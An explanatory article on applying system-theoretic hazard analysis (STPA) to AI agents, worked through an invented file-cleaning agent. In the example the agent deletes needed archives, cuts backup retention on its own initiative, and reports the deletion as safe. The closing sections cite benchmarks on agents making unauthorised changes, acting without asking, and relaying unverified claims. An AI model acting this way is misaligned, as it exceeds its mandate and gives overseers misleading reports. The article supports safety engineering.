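# System-theoretic hazard analysis of AI agents and the effects their own models leave out

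## Safety as a control problem and the effects an agent leaves out of its model

System-theoretic hazard analysis is a safety engineering approach to identifying, before a system goes into use, how it could cause harm. It treats safety as a control problem. People, software and organisations keep a process within limits, and harm follows when that control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed its underlying accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The hazard analysis method based on it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is widely used in aviation, defence and car-making, according to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Researchers have since begun to apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools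 or actuators with limited human direction of each step.

### What an agent's model leaves out

Every agent acts on a simplified model of its surroundings, and its actions can change things that the model has no variable for. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that was carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. The car drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks the people on the pavement. If its model scores travel time and has no term for wet pedestrians, driving fast is optimal. In a real case, a robot vacuum cleaner in a Florida house ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the rooms.

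The survey defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur alongside the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. It excludes system failures and deliberate attacks, so the definition covers harm from an agent that is working. Such harm can occur even when the agent has the right goal. In Boston, self-driving cars with a rule against hitting obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. Users wanted that rule, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would scare the birds off. Their developers later added it.

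Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent might lack such knowledge. Designers find it hard to list side effects in advance. The agent may also end up working in a different place from the one where they trained and tested it. For example, the problem of robot vacuum cleaners catching the hair of people lying on the floor emerged only once the machines were on sale in Asia. Finally, what counts as undesirable varies between users and cultures, which makes it hard to encode.

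The survey sorts side effects by seven properties. Five concern the harm itself: its severity, its frequency, whether it is certain or occurs by chance, whether the agent could have done its task without it, and whether anyone can undo it (a mark on a wall can be undone, unlike a broken vase). The other two bear more directly on detection. The first is whether the side effect stops the agent from finishing its task. Side effects that do are comparatively easy to notice, but designers typically have trouble identifying the others beforehand. The second is observability, which depends on the agent's sensors and on what its model can represent. A robot may fail to register a scratch it has made on a wall, or register it but have no information that anyone minds. In both cases it finishes the job without reporting a problem, so its own account of its work is weak evidence of safety.

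Much of the research in the survey addresses this by modifying the agent, for instance by penalizing it for changing its surroundings relative to a baseline such as their initial state. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that these methods rely heavily on the fidelity of the agent's state representation. This is a serious limitation here, because a penalty on changed features cannot cover features the agent does not represent. One method in the survey avoids this problem by having a person rearrange the environment to make the side effect less likely, while the agent remains unaware of the side effect. The remedy is then in the system around the agent, where safety engineers have traditionally done most of their work.

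### Hazard analysis as a search for broken parts

Engineers use hazard analysis to find out how a system might cause losses, while they can still change the design. Most of the usual tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents begin when something fails.

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through the components one at a time, ask how each could fail, and trace what the failure would do to the rest. A fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook, illustrate the idea behind both methods with a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at operating pressure, and the fragments injure someone. To prevent the accident, engineers break the chain somewhere, for example by using stronger metal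 or putting a barrier around the tank.

The chain also lets analysts calculate how likely failures are to occur together. If a pump fails on one demand in a thousand, and an independent backup pump does too, both fail together on one demand in a million. But analysts can multiply the probabilities like this only if the components behave the same in the system as they do in isolation, interact in direct and known ways, and do not influence one another through feedback. Leveson and Thomas accept that these conditions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems. Software is different because it does not wear out or stop at random. In Leveson's account, it usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, when they made wrong or incomplete assumptions about the system it controls, and the same could be said of the car and the puddle.

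### The Mars Polar Lander

The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that stopped communicating after reaching Mars on 3 December 1999. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) classes its loss as a component interaction accident, which results from interactions between parts that each meet their requirements. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the programme for NASA, gives the details in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

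Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the craft might tip over, so the software read the sensors a hundred times a second and counted two successive positive readings from one leg as a landing. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the craft still hung from its parachute, and the movement set off a brief false signal. In most tests the signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always cover two readings, and the software would then record that leg as having landed and never clear the record.

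About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown data. It first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position and found none, because the jolt had passed. The stored value was still "true", so the software shut down the engines. By JPL's figures, the lander would have hit the ground at roughly 20 metres per second. The craft sent no telemetry during the descent, so this account is a reconstruction, but the board had little doubt about it. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister craft at Martian temperatures, and both runs produced a signal long enough to shut down the engines early.

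In Leveson's reading, no component failed. The sensor noise was normal, and the software did what its requirements said. The JPL report complicates the claim about the software. A system-level requirement forbade any use of the sensor data until the craft was close to the surface, but engineers left that sentence out of the software specification, so the program met its own specification and violated the system-level requirement. Even the original sentence did not mention the false signals that were the reason for it. Leveson and Thomas also attribute the early sensor readings to the software engineers, who wanted to even out the load on the processor. According to JPL, the early start was a system requirement, adopted because sudden jumps in load had caused trouble on other missions. A test of the legs in June 1998 might have exposed the conflict, but the sensors were miswired because of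 a faulty drawing, and nobody repeated the test after technicians corrected the wiring.

A fault tree can include the event that caused this accident. NASA had lost another Mars spacecraft that September, and in response more than fifty senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a premature touchdown signal. The team then relied on the manufacturer's description of the software's design and testing, and JPL records that this left them with no concerns. Leveson and Thomas's statement that methods of this kind "cannot identify" such causes therefore goes too far, since the team had identified the right event. But the team did not work out what value the software would be holding at 40 metres and how it had got there, and a fault tree gives little help with that. The event also has no natural failure rate to use in a probability calculation, because the engines stop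 every time the signal lasts long enough. It is impossible to know whether a different method would have led the same team to question the manufacturer's description.

### Constraints and the control loop

The basic unit in STAMP is the constraint, whereas in older models it is the event. A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to avoid a hazardous state. For the lander, one such constraint was that the descent engines must stay on until the craft reaches the surface. Losses occur when interactions among people, machines and the environment violate these constraints, and the analyst's job is to find out why the controls could not enforce them. Broken parts are one of several ways control can be inadequate. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the usual combination of a failure's likelihood and severity.

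Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it exists only at the level of the whole system in its surroundings. Reliability, by contrast, belongs to a component, so an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert but much less safe. Similarly, an AI agent's command to delete old files may be harmless on one machine and disastrous on another, and testing the agent alone cannot determine which.

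STAMP describes the enforcement of constraints with the feedback loop of control engineering. Its terms are few.

| Term | Meaning | On the Mars Polar Lander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | A person, program or organisation that issues commands to keep a process within limits | The landing software |
| Controlled process | Whatever the controller acts on | The descending craft and its engines |
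| Control action | A command by which the controller changes or constrains the process | Shutting down the descent engines |
| Feedback | Information about the process that returns to the controller | Readings from the leg sensors and the radar |
| Process model | What the controller believes about the state and workings of the process | The stored value "true" for touchdown |
| Control structure | The hierarchy of controllers, control actions and feedback paths in a system | The software, with the engineers and managers above it |

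Engineers use "believes" as shorthand. The process model is a mental model in a person and may be only a few variables in a program. The controller uses this model to choose its next action, the action changes the process, and feedback updates the model. *Engineering a Safer World* lists four conditions for this to work: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. The car at the puddle has a goal and brakes, but its model of the process is inadequate, and perhaps its way of observing the process is too.

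A process model can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or late. The lander's software had a variable for touchdown, but its value was wrong. A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows a deeper kind of error, in which the model leaves out an effect entirely. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which began to react with the catalyst. Gas built up. A protective device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, and the pressure rose further. Meanwhile, the operators added heat because the reactor seemed to be starting too slowly. According to Leveson, everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst and that a runaway reaction was therefore impossible. Tests had once supported that belief, but the catalyst's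 composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

The operators' model had no variable for a runaway reaction. An AI agent's side effects are much closer to this kind of omission than to a wrong value in an existing variable. The case is also a reason for caution about the remedy, because the plant's designers had made the same omission.

### The agent as controller and controlled process

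In Leveson and Thomas's control structure for aviation, an airliner's flight automation is both a controller and a controlled process. It sends commands to the aircraft's physical systems and monitors their feedback, while also receiving commands from the flight crew and returning feedback to them.

An AI agent is likewise both a controller and a controlled process. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its file servers. The agent controls the servers through the commands it runs, which are its control actions, and its feedback is whatever those commands return. The company's staff control the agent by giving it instructions, granting or withdrawing permissions, and stopping it if they choose. Their feedback comes from the agent's messages, from logs, and from the servers themselves if anyone checks them.

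At least two process models can therefore be wrong. The agent's model of the servers may omit, for example, another department's dependence on a folder. The staff's model has to cover the agent as well as the servers, and the staff may overestimate what the agent takes into account or not know that it can reach that folder. The two errors can arise separately or have a common source, because staff whose only feedback is the agent's own report will miss whatever the agent's model omits. Staff with an independent view of the servers have a chance of noticing the omission.

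Supervising automation is demanding even without AI. Operators who once ran a process by following set procedures now mostly monitor the automation that runs it, and Leveson attributes many of their mistakes to confusion about the system's current state. She expects introducing AI into process control to make these problems worse.

In a control structure diagram, an arrow from staff to agent shows only that a channel for commands exists or will exist. Leveson and Thomas state explicitly that the diagram does not assume that the agent will obey, or that feedback will arrive or be accurate. STPA examines these channels in four steps, from identifying the losses that stakeholders want to prevent to describing scenarios in which control could go wrong.

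## The four steps of the analysis, worked through for a file-cleaning agent

In an invented example, a company's file store is almost full, and an operator asks an AI agent to free some space. The agent can see each folder's size and when a person or program last opened it. Its rule is to delete the largest folders unopened for 60 days. It can also change how long the store keeps backup copies of deleted folders, normally 30 days, because the backups take up space on the same disks.

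On the first day of each quarter, the finance department runs a restore job that rebuilds an accounts database from a few archive folders. The job doesn't use the folders again until the next quarter. The agent has no information about this job. On 10 September it finds the archive folders, last opened on 1 July, and deletes them. To free more space, it also reduces the time the system keeps backups to 14 days. Free space rises and no command returns an error, so the agent reports that the deletion was safe. The backup copies expire on 24 September, and the restore job fails on 1 October.

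Ideally, analysts would apply STPA to this system before anyone switched the agent on, without knowing what would happen. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps that build on one another, and analysts can revise earlier results as they learn more.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and the system boundary

The analysts start by identifying the people who have a stake in the system. They ask what each person values and restate it as a loss, such as an injury, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. The company in the example chooses two losses: the loss of records it needs (L-1) and an interruption to its work (L-2).

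Next, the analysts draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include whatever the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind or move the nearest town, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the escape is the hazard and the wind is part of the environment. In the example, the boundary includes the operator, the agent, the file store and the restore job, because the company can change all four. The auditors who will ask for the accounts are outside it. Including the restore job takes some judgement, and a team that thought of its project as "the agent and the disks" might well leave it out.

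A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. For each hazard, the analysts write down the system, the condition and the linked losses, then invert the condition to get a safety constraint.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H-1: The file store lacks data that a person or scheduled job still needs | L-1, L-2 | SC-1: The file store must hold all data that a person or scheduled job still needs |
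| H-2: The file store has too little free space for new data | L-2 | SC-2: The file store must have enough free space for new data |
| H-3: The file store has no usable backup of data that a person or scheduled job still needs | L-1 | SC-3: The file store must have a usable backup of all such data |

A constraint can also cover what should happen if a hazard occurs anyway. Here, SC-4 could require that if needed data goes missing, someone finds out and recovers it before its next use.

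Inverting a hazard is mechanical, but wording it well is harder. "The agent deletes folders" cannot be a hazard, because the agent has to delete folders to do its job, just as an airliner has to fly. "The agent misjudges a folder" is a possible cause of a hazard, and naming causes this early makes it easier to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas also warn against the word "unsafe", because it doesn't specify the condition. They suggest grouping hazards when there are more than about seven to ten.

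The most important words in the example are "still needs" in H-1. If the analysts had written "lacks recently used data", they would have copied the agent's own criterion into their definition of harm, and deleting the archive folders would have counted as safe.

### Step 2: the control structure

In the second step, the analysts use the constraints to build a model of who controls what. They give each controller responsibilities, work out what its process model must contain for the controller to meet them, and from that derive the feedback it needs. In Leveson and Thomas's example, one of the responsibilities of an aircraft's brake controller is to pulse the brakes in a skid. Its process model must therefore include whether the aircraft is skidding, which wheel-speed readings can indicate.

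In the example, the operator is at the top of the control structure, the agent is in the middle and the file store is at the bottom. The operator grants and withdraws permission to delete folders, and receives the agent's report. The agent sends the store commands to delete folders or change the backup period, and receives folder sizes, access dates and error messages. The store also shows the operator how much free space it has. The restore job is beside the store and reads folders from it, which is an ordinary exchange of data rather than control or feedback. If a folder is missing, the job sends a failure notice to the operator, but it has no connection to the agent.

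| Controller | Responsibility | What its process model must include | Feedback in the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Free enough space by deleting folders that nobody needs [SC-1, SC-2] | Free space; which folders a person or job still needs | Folder sizes, last access dates, error messages |
| Operator | Keep the agent away from folders that a person or job still needs [SC-1] | Which folders a person or job still needs; what the agent has deleted | The agent's report, free space, and a failure notice when the restore job next runs |

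Both controllers need timely feedback about which folders are still in use, and neither gets it. According to Leveson and Thomas, just drawing the control structure can make flaws obvious, such as a controller that can act but lacks the feedback to choose a safe action.

In this step, analysts mainly have to judge how much to include. They usually begin with a few broad elements and add detail later. The restore job appears in the model only if one of them knows about it or asks the right person. Without it, they could still see that the agent has to know which folders people need and that an access date is a poor substitute for that knowledge, but they would have no specific case to examine.

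Errors about the type of connection matter less. If the analysts mistake a control action for feedback, they will miss it in step 3, but step 4 covers missing and delayed feedback, so they should still find the same scenario.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analysts now take each control action in the model and ask in what context it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen:

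- The controller does not provide the action.
- The controller provides it.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long.

Providing an action can be wrong because the action is never safe in that context, or because the controller applies too much or too little of it or applies it in the wrong direction.

The example has four control actions and therefore 16 combinations. The table leaves out four, marked with a dash, because they would largely repeat other entries. A full analysis would consider these too.

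| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent deletes a folder | The store is filling up and holds folders that nobody needs [H-2] | The restore job will read the folder at a later run [H-1] | The job needs the folder one last time, and the agent deletes it before that run [H-1] | Not applicable |
| Agent shortens the backup period | – | The new period ends before the next restore run, and the backups hold the only copy of a folder the job needs [H-3] | – | The short period stays in force after the clean-up, so the store soon discards backups of files that staff delete by mistake [H-3] |
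| Operator grants permission to delete | – | The permission covers folders that the restore job will read [H-1] | – | Not applicable |
| Operator withdraws permission | The agent is deleting folders that the restore job will read [H-1] | The store is almost full and the agent has not yet freed any space [H-2] | The operator acts weeks after the clean-up, and the agent has meanwhile deleted folders that people need [H-1] | Not applicable |

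The last column applies only to actions that continue over time. A shorter backup period stays in force until someone changes it, whereas deleting a folder is a single command. If the deletion breaks off halfway, the command was carried out improperly, which the analysts deal with in step 4. Granting and withdrawing permission are also single commands, so a permission that lasts too long appears in the table as a late withdrawal. Leveson and Thomas show that the analysis covers the same problems whether engineers model braking as one continuous action or as separate "start" and "stop" commands.

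The claim that the four categories are "provably complete" is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only the types of unsafe action. The contexts that make an action unsafe are open-ended, and none of the four categories would lead an analyst to think of a restore job in the finance department.

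Written out in full, an unsafe control action has five parts.

| Part | UCA-1 | UCA-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | The agent | The operator |
| Type | provides | does not provide |
| Control action | the command to delete a folder | the command to withdraw permission |
| Context | when the restore job will read that folder at a later run | when the agent is deleting folders that the restore job will read |
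| Hazard | [H-1] | [H-1] |

The context must describe the actual situation, whatever the controller believes. "The agent deletes a folder that it wrongly believes is unused" would be incorrect, because the belief is one possible cause of the action, and causes belong in step 4. This rule is particularly useful when the agent's model is incomplete, because analysts can record a context that the agent cannot represent, as in UCA-1.

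Engineers must also assume the worst case. Leveson and Thomas do not let them strike out an unsafe control action because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work as intended when someone needs it. UCA-1 therefore stays in the analysis, even though the store keeps backups for 30 days and copies of folders deleted on 10 September would last until 10 October, nine days after the restore run. The agent itself weakens this safeguard by cutting the backup period to 14 days.

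The analysts can turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on its controller. UCA-1 implies that the agent must not delete a folder that the restore job will read in a later run. UCA-2 implies that the operator must withdraw permission if the agent is deleting such folders. Neither the agent nor the operator has enough information to comply reliably, and the analysts have to find out why.

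### Step 4: from guide phrases to loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how a hazard could occur. Leveson and Thomas distinguish two types. In one, a controller issues an unsafe control action, perhaps because its decision rule is flawed or its process model is wrong. In the other, the controller acts correctly but its command does not have the right effect. For instance, the agent might command the store to delete a temporary folder containing a link to the archive, and the store might follow the link and delete the archive too.

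Analysts used to look for causes with a diagram from Leveson's 2012 book. It shows the control loop surrounded by guide phrases such as "feedback delays" and "inadequate or missing feedback". *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) reproduces the diagram with a note that it is only a starting point, but many people treated it as a checklist. Shigeru Kanemoto, who led a Japanese committee on STAMP, describes this in JASA's *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由* (2025), a note on why the terminology changed. He recalls Leveson telling an audience in Japan in 2015 that the term "hazard causal factors" had been a mistake for this reason. His committee then renamed its "guide words" "hint words".

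A checklist separates causes that do harm in combination. For the file store, it might produce the entries "access date misleading", "backup period too short" and "report incomplete". Each looks like a minor defect, and the list doesn't show that together they can destroy the archive without anyone noticing until October. Leveson and Thomas say that considering factors one at a time amounts to a failure mode and effects analysis, the method that STPA was meant to improve on.

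Their handbook asks for whole scenarios, but analysts still have to work backward from each unsafe control action to its causes, and beginners can get stuck. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that this part of the method "feels ad-hoc" compared with step 3. In his top-down alternative, analysts first write four broad scenarios for each unsafe control action, which together cover the whole control loop, and then add detail. The four scenarios for UCA-1 would be as follows.

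| Class of scenario | General form | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Controller | The controller has correct information about the context and gives the command anyway | The agent has a list of folders that the job reads, but deletes one to reach its target for free space |
| 2. Feedback | The context is true, but the controller's information does not show it | The job will read the folder, but the agent has only its size and access date |
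| 3. Control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | A deletion command from an earlier clean-up is still in a queue and reaches the store late |
| 4. Controlled process | The process does not receive the command, but behaves as if it had | The store automatically removes its oldest folders when it is full |

The story at the start of the example belongs to class 2. Class 1 cannot happen in the original design, where the agent has no list of folders, but it becomes possible once engineers add one. The analysts can therefore use class 1 to test their remedy.

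The analysts ask what could cause each scenario, first assuming that something fails and then assuming that everything works as specified. Thomas demonstrates the second question on the Mars Polar Lander. If the sensors are working but signal a touchdown in the air, they must have registered enough vibration to trigger the signal. So the analysts ask specialists what could shake the legs that hard during the descent. Possible causes include the legs unfolding and the parachute opening. Thomas already knew what had happened, so the demonstration cannot prove that the original team would have found the fault, but an analyst could ask the question without that knowledge.

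The same reasoning works for the file store. If the access date is accurate and the agent still classes a needed folder as unused, nobody has opened that folder for 60 days. The analysts can ask the company's departments which folders they need but open less often than every 60 days. The finance department would probably mention its restore job, and others might mention legal archives or disaster-recovery copies. The analysts don't have to know about the restore job beforehand, as long as they ask someone who does. Thomas reports that specialists in one real project took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes of this kind.

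Time matters because the number of scenarios grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a small system with five components and 20 control actions, which could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The nine entries in the table for the file store give 36 scenarios under Thomas's scheme. The top-down order saves some of this work because analysts look for solutions to the broad scenarios first and add detail only where they have not found one (Thomas, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, 2024).

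Thomas lists trials of the approach since 2016 in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, car-making and software. He says it found previously overlooked scenarios in all of them, including catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. These results are encouraging, but they are reported by the method's developer, and analysts who take a fresh look at a complex system will often find something new whatever method they use. Thomas also acknowledges that the approach has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

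### The agent's report as feedback to the operator

UCA-2 concerns the operator, who lets the agent keep its permission while it deletes the archive. The operator's main feedback is the agent's report that the deletion was safe. An analyst can treat this report like a sensor reading and ask what must be true for a working agent to produce it. Here, the deleted folders must have had old access dates, and the store must have returned no errors. The report is reliable evidence of those two facts, but the operator takes it as evidence that nobody needed the folders.

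Leveson and Thomas include this kind of problem, in which a sensor reading is correct but misleading, among the causes of inadequate feedback. When an aircraft's wheels lock, for example, a wheel-speed sensor correctly reads zero although the aircraft is still moving.

The free-space display comes directly from the store, but it provides no evidence about H-1. It would show the same increase if the agent had deleted a folder of the same size that nobody needed. An operator who sees that the display matches the agent's report may become more confident for no good reason.

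The first feedback that depends on the missing folders is the failure notice on 1 October, a week after the backups expire. Even then, the operator may assume that the failure is unrelated to the clean-up, because the agent reported that the deletion was safe. That would be a class 1 scenario, in which the controller has the right information but does not act on it.

In the remaining two classes, the operator withdraws permission in time, but the change may fail to reach the store, or the store may receive it and still finish the deletions already under way.

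### From scenarios to requirements

The analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements. These can change any part of the system, including the agent, its feedback, the store and the operator's procedures.

| Requirement | Scenario it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| R-1: The agent must have a current list of the folders that scheduled jobs read before it deletes anything | UCA-1, class 2 |
| R-2: The agent must move folders to separate storage instead of deleting them, and that storage must keep them until every quarterly job has run | UCA-1, classes 1 and 2 |
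| R-3: The store must reject any backup period that ends before the next restore run | Agent shortens the backup period too far |
| R-4: The operator must do a test run of the restore job after each clean-up, while the backups still exist | UCA-2, class 2 |
| R-5: The store must stop all deletions as soon as the operator withdraws permission | UCA-2, class 4 |

These requirements differ in how much the designers need to know. R-1 protects only the folders on the list, so it fails for any job whose folders nobody thought to list. R-2 also protects folders used by jobs the designers don't know about, if those jobs run at least once a quarter and report missing folders. It would not protect a folder that someone opens once a year for the annual audit.

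Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to record how each result leads to the next, so that engineers can trace R-2 back through UCA-1 and H-1 to the two losses. They also recommend writing down the assumptions behind the analysis. If the finance department later introduces an annual job, engineers can see that R-2 assumed a three-month cycle and that they need to keep the folders longer.

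## Gaps in the process model and how the analysis finds them

The file-cleaning agent deletes the archive because its process model includes each folder's size and last access date but nothing about the restore job. According to Leveson and Thomas, a process model can be flawed because feedback is incorrect, late or missing, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback. Analysts can also sort the flaws by what is wrong with the model itself, which makes it easier to choose a remedy.

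### Five kinds of flaw

| Flaw | The analyst's question | In the file store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong value | What could make the controller hold this value when the truth is different? | The store fails to log some reads, so a folder in daily use looks untouched |
| Stale value | What could change after the controller last checked, and how would it find out? | Someone opens a folder after the agent has read its access date and before the agent deletes it |
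| Wrong dynamics | What does the controller expect this action to do, and when would it do something else? | The agent expects a deletion to affect one folder, but the store follows a link and deletes another |
| Missing feedback | Which feedback would update this variable, and does the design provide it? | The agent has a field for "needed by a job", but nothing ever fills it in |
| Absent variable | Which two situations look identical to the controller but call for different actions? | The agent has no field for jobs at all |

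A stale value, unlike the wrong value in the Mars Polar Lander's software, was correct when the controller stored it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes agents that verify a software library before publishing it, remember that it passed, and skip the check the next time. One such agent accurately remembered the earlier result, but it published three items without checking whether their supporting evidence still held, and that evidence had since failed.

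The pilots' mistaken model of their aircraft's dynamics contributed to a Tupolev airliner's accident in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. According to Leveson and Thomas, the pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment.

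Leveson and Thomas illustrate missing feedback with a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator left out this movement, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. They recommend adding the movement to the software, since stronger pedals or more training would not have fixed the cause.

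A case involving rental cars in Washington state shows how a process model can lack a variable it needs. The rental company had fitted the cars with anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them all, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices had detected the movement correctly and on time, but their process model had no variable for what was moving the car.

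The last two flaws are easy to confuse. Designers can program a controller to stop or ask when a field in its process model is empty, but this doesn't work if the field doesn't exist, because there is nothing to mark as unknown. Adding feedback may not be enough either, since a controller can ignore correct information that its process model has no place for. If the finance department sent the agent a list of its folders, an agent that decides only by size and access date would still delete those folders.

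To find an absent variable, analysts can check whether each term in the context of an unsafe control action appears in the controller's process model. For UCA-1, in which the agent deletes a folder that the restore job will read, they would find that the job is missing from the agent's model. They can also use the table of unsafe control actions to compare situations in which the agent has to delete a folder, described in the "not provided" column, with those in which it must not, described in the "provided" column. If the agent's model does not distinguish between the two, the analysts have found a gap. This works only for contexts that the analysts thought of, so gaps in the designers' own models remain.

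### Why more careful reasoning does not help

Let f be a map from states of the world to states of the agent's model. For the file-cleaning agent, f keeps the free space, folder sizes and access dates and discards everything else. The agent then chooses an action by a rule that uses only the model state.

Suppose two states of the world, s1 and s2, give the same model state, so that f(s1) = f(s2). In s1 the restore job will read a certain folder, so deleting it is hazardous. In s2 nobody needs the folder and the store is nearly full, so the task requires deleting it. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it must treat them alike. Deleting the folder is unsafe in s1, and keeping it fails the task in s2.

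Choosing at random doesn't help. If the rule deletes the folder with probability p, it causes the hazard in s1 with probability p and fails in s2 with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so making the hazard less likely makes failure more likely by the same amount.

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a similar limit for predicting what an action will do. When two situations look the same to a deterministic predictor, it must make the same prediction for both, so in at least one of them it will be off by at least half the difference between the true effects. If deleting a folder would break no jobs in one situation and two in the other, the best single prediction is one job, which is off by one in both situations.

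Computer scientists call this problem perceptual aliasing or state aliasing, and *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) cites work on it from as early as 1992. Control theorists describe a similar problem for supervisors that permit or forbid events. In the theory used by *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015), a specification fails a condition called observability if it requires the supervisor to permit an event after one history and forbid it after another that the supervisor cannot distinguish from the first.

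More careful reasoning over the same model only replaces one rule with another, and the argument covers every rule. To escape it, designers have to change one of its premises:

- New feedback changes f, so that s1 and s2 no longer look the same. A current list of the folders that jobs read would do this, if the agent's rule uses it.
- A narrower task can keep the agent out of s1. For example, the company could let it delete only temporary files that it created itself.
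- A constraint from outside the agent blocks the deletion in s1. The store could refuse to delete any folder that a scheduled job reads. But if the store cannot identify those folders either, it has to block the deletion in s2 as well, and the task suffers.

The argument also assumes that deletion is the only acceptable action in s2. Often another action is acceptable in both states, which removes the dilemma. For example, the agent could move the folder to separate storage or ask the operator.

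Current models often act on ambiguous requests without asking for clarification. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The request was ambiguous in 45 of the tasks. For instance, a user wanted an email from Alice forwarded when two of her messages had the same subject. The system instructions told the models to ask in such cases instead of guessing, but the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of the runs on these tasks.

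### The risk in the file store

Suppose the store has 1,000 folders, 20 of which feed the restore job. The agent deletes 50, and its choice is random with respect to the job. The chance that it misses all 20 is the number of ways to choose 50 folders from the other 980, divided by the number of ways to choose 50 from all 1,000:

C(980, 50) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 0.355

The chance that it deletes at least one folder the job needs is therefore about 0.645. On average it deletes one.

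The agent's model shows no risk because it leaves out the harmful event, so the agent has no probability to underestimate. Asking it to delete only when it is confident would therefore change nothing.

Deleting fewer folders would reduce the risk, but to keep the chance below 5% the agent could delete only two, which would hardly help a store that is running out of space. A partial list would help more. If the agent had a list of 15 of the 20 folders and chose its 50 from the remaining 985, the chance of deleting any of the five unlisted folders would be about 23%.

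Assuming a random choice understates the risk, because the agent's rule favours folders that nobody has opened for 60 days, and by 10 September those include everything the quarterly job uses. If 200 folders meet the 60-day test, including all 20 that the job uses, and the agent picks 50 of the 200 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 20 rises to about 0.998. Using the access date therefore makes the agent more likely to pick archive folders than if it ignored the date.

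### How the gap reaches the operator

The agent's report that the deletion was safe is sincere, in the sense that nothing in the agent's model contradicts it. The operator, who may have been unsure whether anyone needed the folders, reads the report and concludes that nobody did. The variable missing from the agent's model now has a wrong value in the operator's model, and the operator, who might have checked if still unsure, no longer has a reason to.

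The operator may repeat the assurance to a manager, or one agent may pass it to another. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anyone who receives the assurance this way is even less likely to learn that it was based on access dates.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents often complete a task while causing unnoticed damage. In one task, a user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent meets the requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. Four frontier agents completed 95% of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37% without the specific harm the benchmark tests for. These figures do not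 measure how often harm occurs in ordinary work, because the researchers reworded tasks until other, weaker agents caused harm and then selected from those cases. They do show that a test of task completion can miss most of the harm.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* reports lower rates, and it did not select tasks by whether an agent had already failed them. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included a change the user had not authorised, or 4.1% excluding ambiguous tasks. These changes were not necessarily harmful, and the benchmark does not measure their consequences.

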